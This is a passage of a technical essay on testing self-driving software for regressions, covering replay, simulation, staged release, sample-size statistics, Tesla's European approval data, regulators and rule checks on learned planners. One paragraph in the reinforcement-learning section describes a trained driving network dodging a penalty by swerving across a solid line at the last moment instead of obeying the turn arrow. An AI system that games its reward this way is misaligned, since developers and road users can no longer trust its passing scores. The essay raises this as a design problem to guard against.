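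For a car, an entry in the library is usually a recording of a drive, with the video, speed, route and map. Engineers feed the recording to the new version and check what it plans to do. But the old version was driving when the recording was made. If the new version heads one degree further right at 50 km/h, it will be about 25 centimetres to the right of the recorded path after one second and a metre after four, but the video will still show the view from the recorded path. The other drivers in the video will also still react to what the old version did.

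Replay can hide the failure almost completely at a turn-only lane. Suppose the old version moved into the right-hand lane 210 metres before the lights. The recorded car then approaches the junction in the correct lane, so the new version is never tested on the left-turn arrow. The only sign of trouble is that, at the 210-metre mark, the new version plans to stay in its lane for a few more seconds, which looks harmless. Replay works best for decisions that take a second or two, such as braking for a red light.

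A library of recorded failures also contains only those that somebody noticed. Once engineers train the network on the recordings, passing those tests is only weak evidence that it can handle other junctions, so engineers need to keep some recordings out of the training data.

### Simulation

A closed-loop simulator avoids the mismatch. Engineers can run both versions through each scene many times to look for negative flips, and they can have a program search for scenes that nobody has thought of.

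A program that searches for regressions automatically doesn't know the correct behaviour in every scene it generates. Yousefizadeh, Gu and Briand (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, address this with metamorphic relations, which are statements about how the driving should respond to a change in the scene. For example, adding a parked car well away from the road shouldn't alter the choice of lane. Their tool, CoCoMagic, generates scenes and altered copies of them, and checks how badly each version of the driving system violates the relations. It keeps adjusting the scenes and alterations to maximise the difference in violations between the two versions. They tested it on Interfuser, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator.

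Such a search can find situations where the new version is worse, but it can't measure how often they occur on real roads. The simulator may also draw worn paint more clearly than a real camera would record it. Some simulators are themselves neural networks that developers update, and *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) is about regression testing for these learned "world models" and the test programs around them. If the simulator changes between testing the old version and testing the new one, a difference in the results may come from the simulator.

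### Running the new version silently

Customers' cars can test a new version before it controls anything. The driver or the current version drives, while the new version receives the same camera images and computes what it would do. When that differs from what the car actually does, the car uploads a clip. Tesla already selects training clips by comparing its network's predictions with what happens next.

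Silent running tests the new version on real roads and at a large scale. If 100,000 cars each pass ten junctions a day, the new version is tested on a million junctions a day. However, it has the same weakness as replay, because the new version doesn't control the car and so never has to recover from its own mistakes.

A disagreement between the model and the human driver isn't necessarily an error. If they differ at 1% of a million junctions a day, engineers have 10,000 clips a day to sort. If the engineers treat the driver as correct, then wherever the driver rolls through a stop sign, they will count a full stop by the model as a mistake and a rolling stop as a success. The car's computer also needs room for both networks.

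### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer sends the new version to a small group of customers and checks how it drives before sending it to more cars. Tesla did this with V15, and in 2024 it withdrew the first build of version 12.4 after sending it to testers. The new version controls customers' cars for the first time at this stage, so the developer can first observe drift and the reactions of other drivers here.

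For a fair comparison, the first cars to get an update have to resemble the others. The first build of V15 went only to recent Model Y cars in two countries, so comparing them with the rest of the fleet would mix the effect of the software with the effects of the car model and the country. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random which eligible cars get the update first, then comparing them with the other eligible cars over the same weeks. Some situations may still be missing, since cars updated in July will encounter very few school buses before September.

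After full release, the developer can keep counting failures by version and by type of situation. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault this way, after illegal passes rose. Here too, the counts should be per encounter, not per mile.

Monitoring that counts driver interventions misses failures the driver doesn't notice, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane. A program could catch this by comparing the car's path with the arrows on the map, but it would need much the same rule that the developer deleted from the planner.

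### How many passes a comparison takes

Suppose the car fails with probability p each time it passes through a certain kind of situation. The chance of n passes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

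Comparing two versions takes more. The number of passes needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Passes needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
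| 5% | 25% | about 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

In the earlier lane-choice example, a car makes 50 lane choices a day, and 2 in 1,000 of them involve a turn-only lane and a route that goes straight. Each car therefore meets this situation about once every ten days. With 10,000 cars on the new version, the developer would need 80 days to collect 80,000 passes, and might have released another version by then.

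Large regressions are much easier to find. The new model in that example failed 15% of the turn-only cases, so 20 test runs of such cases would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. A small test library is enough to find a regression of that size, if it includes turn-only lanes.

These formulas assume that the passes are independent, but repeated visits to the same junction are not. Suppose the 30,000 clean passes consist of 100 visits to each of 300 junctions, and results at the same junction have a correlation of 0.1. The passes are then equivalent to only about 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or 2,750, independent passes, and the upper limit is about 1 in 900.

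Checking many kinds of situation also produces false alarms. With 24 kinds and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 71% of harmless updates would appear to change at least one kind, if the results are independent. Dividing the 5% by 24 reduces that 71% to about 5%, but raises the number of passes needed from 80,000 to about 154,000.

### Tesla's evidence for European approval

In its *Article 39* submission, Tesla compares collisions in North America with FSD and with manual driving, in Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From January to October 2025, major collisions, in which an airbag or similar device deployed, were 45% less frequent per mile with FSD on highways and 40–69% less on other roads. Minor collisions were 48–59% less frequent. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it.

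Tesla says these comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, or the difficulty of the driving, such as unprotected turns, busy merges and construction zones. Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they may take over where the driving is hardest. Tesla therefore describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. The rates also measure FSD together with its supervising driver, so a regression that drivers usually correct in time would barely change the rates.

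Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the self-published figures Tesla had given to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

Tesla divides the collisions by road type and date but never by software version, which is the main problem for finding regressions. On urban collector roads, which carry traffic within towns, major collisions per mile fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025, and Tesla suggests that software updates contributed. But customers used several versions in each year.

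The submission includes data from around the switch to version 12. In the first quarter of 2024, when both versions 11 and 12 were probably in use, cars with FSD active had 6 major collisions in 10.0 million miles off the highway. In the second quarter, they had 31 in 45.7 million. The rates are similar (0.60 and 0.68 per million miles), but with only six collisions, the true rate in the first quarter could have been from about 0.2 to 1.3. The counts are far too small to show whether the switch made collisions more or less common, let alone lane errors.

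Later figures also show how an average can hide a change. The table gives the number of major collisions with FSD and, in brackets, the rate per million miles.

| Road type | July–September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11 (0.15) | 1 (0.03) |
| Urban collectors | 58 (0.37) | 18 (0.28) |
| Local access | 16 (0.53) | 15 (1.16) |
| All three | 85 (0.33) | 34 (0.32) |

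The overall rate hardly changed, but the rate on local roads more than doubled. At the earlier rate, local roads would have had about 7 major collisions in October instead of 15. Tesla says elsewhere in the submission that it moved from version 13 to version 14 around that time, so the new version is a possible but unproven cause.

However, minor collisions on local roads became slightly less frequent in the same month, and a search across this many road types and quarters is likely to turn up a jump somewhere. Tesla could check by separating October's miles and collisions by software version.

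None of the studies measures lane choice. The one that sounds closest covers 377 million lane changes that FSD made in October and November 2025, with 42 minor collisions. A car that goes straight from a turn-only lane doesn't change lanes, so that study can't capture its error.

The fixed-route tests have no category for lane choice either. FSD passed 99.22% of the 73,230 tests at intersections, and Tesla doesn't say whether any of the 572 failures involved the wrong lane. Highway exits and bus lanes are the nearest categories, and their failures are concentrated in very few places. Tesla gives the daytime results in six groups, apparently one for each city. In one group, the safety driver intervened in 26 of 113 highway-exit tests, and the counts suggest this was the same exit on every run. The other five groups had no failures in 507 tests. Of the 61 daytime failures to stay out of bus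 lanes, 58 come from a single group.

Repeated runs past the same exit are a good way to compare versions. The tests lasted from June to late November 2025, so they probably included both version 13 and version 14. If one version had failed at that exit 5% of the time and the other 25%, about 50 runs with each would probably have been enough to detect the difference. But Tesla pooled all the runs, and the submission gives no figures comparing two versions in the same situation.

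Tesla also reports about a million miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision due to FSD. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a true rate of up to three such collisions per million miles. By Tesla's figures, European owners driving manually with the safety features have about 1.2 major or minor collisions per million miles, so they would have roughly a 31% chance of driving the same distance without one.

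### Logs kept by owners

Tesla owners publish some of the comparison that the company leaves out. On the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer-run website, they log their drives, the software version and each time they had to take over. Readers can use these logs to calculate miles per intervention for each version.

Owners who log their drives are not typical, and they differ in what they consider a critical intervention. Enthusiasts may take a new version to the junctions where the last one failed, which makes the update look worse. If owners log 20 critical interventions with a version, at most a handful are likely to be lane errors, so a change in the number of lane errors could be due to chance. The data may reveal a big change in overall reliability, but too few lane errors are logged to rule out a regression at turn-only lanes.

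A single careful owner could do better at one junction. Suppose the car handles a turn-only lane on the owner's commute correctly 20 times out of 20 before an update, and fails 6 times out of 20 after it. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time. Conditions would have to match before and after the update. The owner would also have to choose the junction before the update, because a junction chosen after a bad failure is likely to look worse than it is.

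### What regulators can demand

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before putting a driver-assistance system on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards, so Tesla can send out an update without prior approval (Electrek, 2026).

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested FSD for more than 18 months before it gave the first European approval. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs that RDW did itself, on test tracks and public roads. Even if every run had passed through a turn-only lane without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate there would be about 3 in 1,000. RDW also checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, but it doesn't mention comparing one software version with another.

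RDW now requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". This suggests a rate below about one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres, but a wrong lane choice that the driver corrects probably wouldn't count as one.

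UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe, requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing whether a software update affects anything the type approval covers. A recent update shows how such a check can work. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a lower cap on how far the car may exceed the speed limit. According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW concluded that the changes would have no negative or unexpected effect on the driving. RDW did not change the approval document, and it informed the nine other EU countries that had adopted its approval.

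This case was easy because the changes mostly concerned settings and the product's name. To check a retrained network, a regulator would need test results from both versions for each kind of situation. American results can't substitute for these, since RDW says the European and American versions are not comparable.

American regulators can demand a lot of information once they open an investigation. In the turn-only-lane case, besides requesting the tests and the list of software changes, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess how each change affects safety and to provide evidence of any expected or actual reduction in violations. The request also covers changes that Tesla might release within the next 120 days, so the agency can examine some updates before customers get them.

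But NHTSA asks specifically for reductions in the fault under investigation. An update could reduce red-light violations and make the car worse in school zones, and Tesla might mention only the improvement. If NHTSA also asked for negative flips and the number of passes by each version in each kind of situation, the decline in school zones would be harder to miss.

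## Whether to keep, restore or teach the rules

A developer who finds that a new version goes straight on from turn-only lanes can put a hand-written rule back in the car or change the training so that the network learns the right behaviour. Tesla and Wayve argue for leaving the driving to one trained network. Mobileye and Waymo argue for combining learned models with parts that engineers specify. All four companies sell the approach they argue for, and they publish many more reasons than measurements to support it.

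### The case for one trained network

Elluswamy mainly argues that nobody can write human judgement down well enough. In his October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, he gives the example of braking for an obstacle. A car can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on the speed and the situation. His videos show FSD waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and reversing to go round geese that were standing still. In a post on X, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and says networks trained on human driving learn human values.

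This argument doesn't fit turn-only lanes well, because the law already requires the turn. Elluswamy could reply that even an arrow has exceptions, and that a rigid rule would make the car disobey a police officer who waves it straight on. But it is much easier to write down a few exceptions to a traffic law than to specify the right moment to brake in every situation.

Mobileye's executives also question whether a car should simply take its values from drivers. On a residential street, driving slowly leaves more time to react if a child runs out from between parked cars, but holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want this balance to be transparent so that regulators can have a say, whereas a network trained on people's driving stores it in its weights. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, thinks it naive to expect an intelligent machine's behaviour to trace back to a single line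 of code. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says engineers now have very good tools for understanding networks, though he doesn't name any.

Elluswamy also argues that separate modules lose information when one passes its results to the next. In one of his videos, a car ahead spins out on a highway, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. FSD is braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car reaches the barrier. A planner that received only that car's position and speed might have mistaken the spin for a lane change.

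Waymo largely agrees about the lost information. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that engineers can't list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's modules therefore pass each other learned vectors (lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training) as well as recognisable objects. So the lost information is an argument against narrow connections between modules, which a system can widen without giving up the modules.

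Mobileye argues that recognisable outputs also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) gives the example of a rare farm vehicle, which a camera is much more likely to see somewhere in the picture than directly ahead, where it affects the driving. A network that also has to name the vehicles in view can learn from all of these sightings. Similarly, a network that has to name every arrow can learn from arrows in other lanes. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) describes cases where training end to end needs exponentially more examples than training a system with meaningful parts.

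However, extra outputs don't always help. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, trained a driving network with and without additional perception tasks. It scored 86.1 out of 100 with them and 86.6 without. This is a small difference in one small network, but it is the opposite of what Mobileye's argument predicts.

### Whether one network scales

Wayve's argument rests mainly on scale. Kendall says that no training set can contain everything a car will meet, so the network has to generalise. He says that one network trained across many countries and vehicles does this better than code written for each. He cites a Nissan that journalists rode in around Tokyo, four months after Wayve got the car and began driving in the city. That is fast progress, but demonstration drives give little evidence of how the system handles situations that a car meets once a year.

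For rare situations, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worked out how slowly a small network learns if common situations have several acceptable answers. Suppose the rare situation appears with probability p in each of T training steps. Its examples all push the weights the same way, so their effect grows with p · T. The common examples push the weights in random directions, because each records only one of the acceptable answers. Their effect grows with √(T/d), where d is the number of values in each input. The network learns the rare situation only when the first effect outweighs the second, which requires roughly

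T ≥ 1 / (d · p²)

A situation that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many training steps. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that deep networks do worse.

By the same formula, a developer can cut the required training by a factor of a million by counting each turn-only clip 1,000 times, which raises p about a thousandfold. Tesla and Wayve both select difficult clips, so the result is mainly evidence against just collecting more ordinary driving data. Kendall doesn't defend that approach either. He says that simply scaling up Wayve's current method would eventually produce a car that can drive anywhere, but would take an infeasible amount of data.

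In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimated how long it could take to remove rare failures one at a time. In their example, 1,000 corner cases each occur with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, so the system fails about once in a million hours. To reduce that to once in ten million hours, the developer has to fix 900 of the cases. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would encounter about one failure a day, and they estimate that fixing the 900 cases would take about three years.

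This estimate is too optimistic even on its own assumptions, because discoveries slow down as the developer fixes more cases. When 500 remain, the fleet meets a new one only every two days. With this slowdown, the work takes 1,000 × ln(10), or about 2,300 days, more than six years. Nobody knows how many corner cases there really are, and the estimate also assumes that no repair creates a new one. If every ten repairs created three new ones of the same rarity, the work would take about nine years. A larger fleet would shorten the time in proportion, and repairs that also fix similar cases would shorten it too.

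### What the mixed designs keep

Mobileye wants engineers to program whatever they can calculate exactly. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that when someone asks ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it writes a short program to do it. The driving equivalent might be a car's stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) for speed v and braking rate b. A car travelling at 14 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² stops in 14 metres, and there is no reason to train a network to estimate that from examples. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says the company's formal safety model, RSS, contains principles that "don't need to be learned".

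In 2024 Mobileye cited Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be good enough for driverless cars. Waymo has since moved closer to Tesla's view. It writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that many specialised modules became unmaintainable, and that it prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. But it also has a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars.

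Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar". His statement deserves some weight because Waymo tried such systems, but the company hasn't published the comparison. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo.

General Motors has a similar design. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes hand-specified limits that act directly on the planned path, such as safety margins and the edge of the drivable area. He also warns that putting limits around an otherwise pure end-to-end model makes it safer but no easier to inspect, and doesn't reduce its need for data.

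Mosaic and RAD-LAD, two of the combined planners described earlier, both scored higher on interPlan than the planners they were built from. Kendall's objection that hybrids "can get the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity, is therefore not true in general. But a combination can also go badly wrong, depending on its details.

### A rule check on the learned plan

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a rule check on a real car in San Francisco. It works like this:

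1. The learned planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. Hand-written code checks whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path breaks a traffic law, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
4. If it fails, the program generates simple alternatives that follow the lanes, such as keeping a steady speed or making an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and picks the one closest to the learned path.

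The learned planner had trained on 300 hours of human driving. The researchers counted these events in simulation:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the rule check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The check removed 95% of the collisions. Doubling the training data from 150 to 300 hours helped much less, reducing the planner's average error four seconds ahead only from 1.22 to 1.18 metres. The check also reduced hard braking, and its main drawback was slower driving. In more than 150 miles of road tests, it was in control about 7.9% of the time. The planner was weak by today's standards, so a check on a current system would have fewer collisions to prevent.

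SafetyNet's legal checks cover stop signs, right of way, red lights and the edge of the road. They don't cover lane arrows, so SafetyNet could approve a path that goes straight on from a left-turn-only lane. An engineer would have to add code that looks up the arrow for the car's lane and rejects any path that leaves the junction in another direction. The engineer would also have to take care over how the program selects an alternative. An emergency stop lies along the same line as the rejected path, so the program might rate the stop as closer than the left turn and halt the car with traffic behind it.

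A check can't enforce an arrow that is missing from its input data. In the earlier example, the new model went straight on in 300 of 2,000 turn-only cases. Suppose 120 of those errors happened because the cameras missed the arrow. If the check relies on the same camera results, it can prevent at most the other 180. A check that uses the map instead could prevent most of the 300, but it would also reject lawful paths wherever the map is out of date.

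Waymo's validation layer may share some information with the models it checks, although Waymo calls the layer independent. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's main model produces the objects and road elements that make validation possible, as well as "signals for trajectory validation". If the software failed to recognise the construction zone in the Bay Area incident, for example, a check using the same information could not have enforced any rule about that zone.

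The check can also miss combinations of problems. In one simulated failure, SafetyNet let the car drive close to the center line. Each path was acceptable until an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, and by then there was no comfortable alternative.

Too much caution can leave a car barely moving. Sima and colleagues added a fallback to a learned planner that replaced its path with one of 20 standard paths whenever the planner seemed too uncertain. The share of paths without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to between 99.1% and 99.7%, depending on how they measured uncertainty. But the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the overall score fell from 90.3 to about 65. This fallback responded to uncertainty rather than to a broken traffic rule, and it used the paths that were best on average, regardless of the scene. A check that acts only on a clear violation should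 interrupt the car much less.

### Using the old rules as a teacher

A developer can also run the rules on the training computers and teach the network to predict their outputs. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind, and *Hydra-MDP++* extends it.

The researchers group 700,000 recorded paths and keep one typical path from each group, giving a fixed menu of several thousand. For every training scene, hand-written programs score each path on the menu for things like collisions, progress and staying on the road. The network receives only the camera images, the car's own motion and the navigation command, and learns to predict both these scores and the human driver's choice. The loss for each score is logarithmic, as in the stop-sign example. If the program gives an illegal path 0, the loss is about 2.3 when the network predicts 0.9 and about 0.1 when it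 predicts 0.1. In the car, the network predicts the scores for the whole menu and picks the path with the best combination. The scoring programs run only during training.

For turn-only lanes, the developer would write a program that gives a score of 0 to every path that goes straight on from a left-only lane. This gets much more out of the clips than imitation does. In the earlier example, the driver's route went straight on in only five of the 50 turn-only clips, but the program can mark the straight path as illegal in all 50. If the paint in a clip is worn, the program can also use a map or an older picture of the arrow, and a person can check its scores before training.

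The measured results are good overall, with some losses. When Li and colleagues added rules to the original set, including ones for driving direction and lane keeping, the scores of their larger network changed as follows:

| Score | Original rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the right direction | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Lane keeping | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 98.6 | 97.8 |
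| Progress | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| Overall | 83.4 | 84.1 |

Plans in the wrong direction fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, but plans that left the drivable area rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 100 more in a test with about 12,000 scenes. The researchers call the effect on the older scores negligible. I think an increase of more than half in one kind of failure deserves more attention, but the effect may not be consistent, because the smaller network left the road slightly less often with the added rules.

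A network also learns the teacher's mistakes. The lane-keeping rule in *Hydra-MDP++* gives a path full marks only if the car stays within half a metre of the middle of a lane the whole time. Halfway through a change between lanes 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.75 metres from the middle of either, so a path that includes this moment fails. The rule therefore discourages the lane change a car needs to get out of a turn-only lane. The traffic-light rule checks only whether a car drives over a pedestrian crossing on red, so it would not catch a car running a red light at a junction without a crossing.

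Even so, a network can do better than hand-written code that uses similar rules. The larger network scored 91.0 on the standard version of the test, and the hand-written PDM-Closed scored 89.1 despite receiving the true positions of all objects. Part of the gap may come from a limitation in how PDM-Closed brakes. The network learned from the scoring programs, not from PDM-Closed's driving, so it wasn't trained to copy that limitation.

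### Collecting or generating the missing case

If the training clips contain too few turn-only lanes, the developer can look for more. Mobileye's tool Meteor automates the search. A language model that can interpret video examines a failure and proposes a cause, for example "the car goes straight on from a left-only lane when the road ahead is open". It then writes several queries for a database of driving clips, such as "left arrow, open road ahead" and "worn arrow beside a through lane". If the network does much worse than average on the clips these queries return, Meteor treats the explanation as confirmed and adds the clips to the training data.

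Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe this as a different goal for training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all clips. Theirs is

min over w of [ max over s of (average loss on variations of situation s) ]

where w stands for the network's weights. In the earlier example, the squared steering error was 400 in the turn-only clips and about 4 overall. An average hides the 400, but this formula picks it out and keeps the training on it until some other situation is worse. Averaging over many variations of the situation also prevents a single mislabelled clip from taking over.

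When companies don't have enough real clips, they generate them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a second tool, Genario, which recreates a failure as synthetic video and varies the light, weather and road layout. Waymo (2026) generates camera and lidar images of events such as a car driving the wrong way. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.) Tesla has trained a network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras and responds to the car's steering and braking. Elluswamy showed it replaying an old failure, in which FSD had come rather close to a pedestrian, with a newer version of FSD that moved aside sooner. He also showed it changing a recorded scene so that another car cut in.

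Mobileye gives no figures for how many failures Meteor has removed. Its published examples mostly involve detecting things, such as half-hidden pedestrians and debris. A turn-only lane is harder, because the clips have to show what the car should do, and some of the drivers in them will have ignored the arrow. Generated video may also show worn arrows too clearly or in the wrong place, in which case the driving network will learn those errors.

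More training on one situation can also make a system worse at handling others, as it did in Guan and Li's experiment. SafetyNet's planner was trained on examples that started from shifted positions, to teach it to recover from drift. It occasionally failed to give way to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which the paper attributes to those examples.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward can include a penalty each time the simulated car goes straight from a turn-only lane. Unlike imitation, this can teach the car to obey an arrow even if no driver in the clips faced the same conflict.

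The size of the penalty matters because the network can't always be sure of the arrow. Suppose a detour costs it c points and the penalty is λ points. If the network's inputs indicate a probability q that the lane is for turning only, going straight on gives the better average score whenever

q · λ < c

If a detour loses 60 points and going straight from a turn-only lane loses 100, the best policy goes straight unless the lane is more than 60% likely to be turn-only. If the penalty for going straight is raised to 1,000, the policy takes the detour whenever that likelihood is above 6%, so it makes many needless detours where the paint is dirty or badly lit. A hand-written rule also needs a threshold for doubtful arrows, but an engineer can read it in the code and change it without retraining the network.

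The network may also learn to avoid the penalty without following the rule. If the program only checks which lane the car is in when it enters the junction, the car can avoid the penalty by swerving over the solid line at the last moment. The developer then has to add a penalty for that too. Nebot and Berrio Perez list reward design among the main limits of the method, along with simulator realism and the computing power required.

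Tesla, Waymo and GM all describe this kind of training. Waymo's simulator rewards and penalises the driving model, GM mentions penalties for collisions and crossing boundaries, and Tesla's Elluswamy described letting the car drive in the generated video for long periods to check that it doesn't collide. None of the companies says how much the penalties reduced traffic violations. GIGAFLOW scored high on nuPlan when given perfect perception, so its score doesn't show how such a planner would handle a worn arrow.

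### Where the companies actually differ

The companies use much the same training methods. Waymo trains its modules together, and Tesla's network can output objects and road boundaries. Kendall says Wayve can't just add data and hope that errors go away, so it needs an architecture that is safe by design. Waymo says something similar, and Wayve's diagram includes the "safety expert sub-system" mentioned earlier.

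Waymo and Tesla disagree more clearly about what has to run in the car. Waymo wants the model there to output recognisable objects so that a separate system can check each path. Tesla's Elluswamy says the car shouldn't need such outputs to drive in real time, though it can spend longer reasoning when a situation requires it. Tesla hasn't said whether any code can reject the network's path for breaking a traffic law. Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based", so it may contain fewer hand-written rules than the word "validation" suggests.

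Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the products. In a car with FSD (Supervised), an attentive driver does the job of a rule check. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, so they will follow any illegal path that the software doesn't reject. As Tesla expands its own driverless service, it loses that human check too, which strengthens the case for an automatic one.

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to know that the rule about turn-only lanes exists. The old code records that rule, so it is useful even to a developer who doesn't plan to run it in a car again.

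The methods also work well together, because a check can measure whether the training has succeeded. A developer could put the turn-only rule back as a check, retrain the network, and count how often the check still rejects the network's path. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 independent encounters without a rejection would suggest that the network now breaks the rule in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. But the developer would have to confirm that the check still receives the arrows, because without them it would never reject a path.
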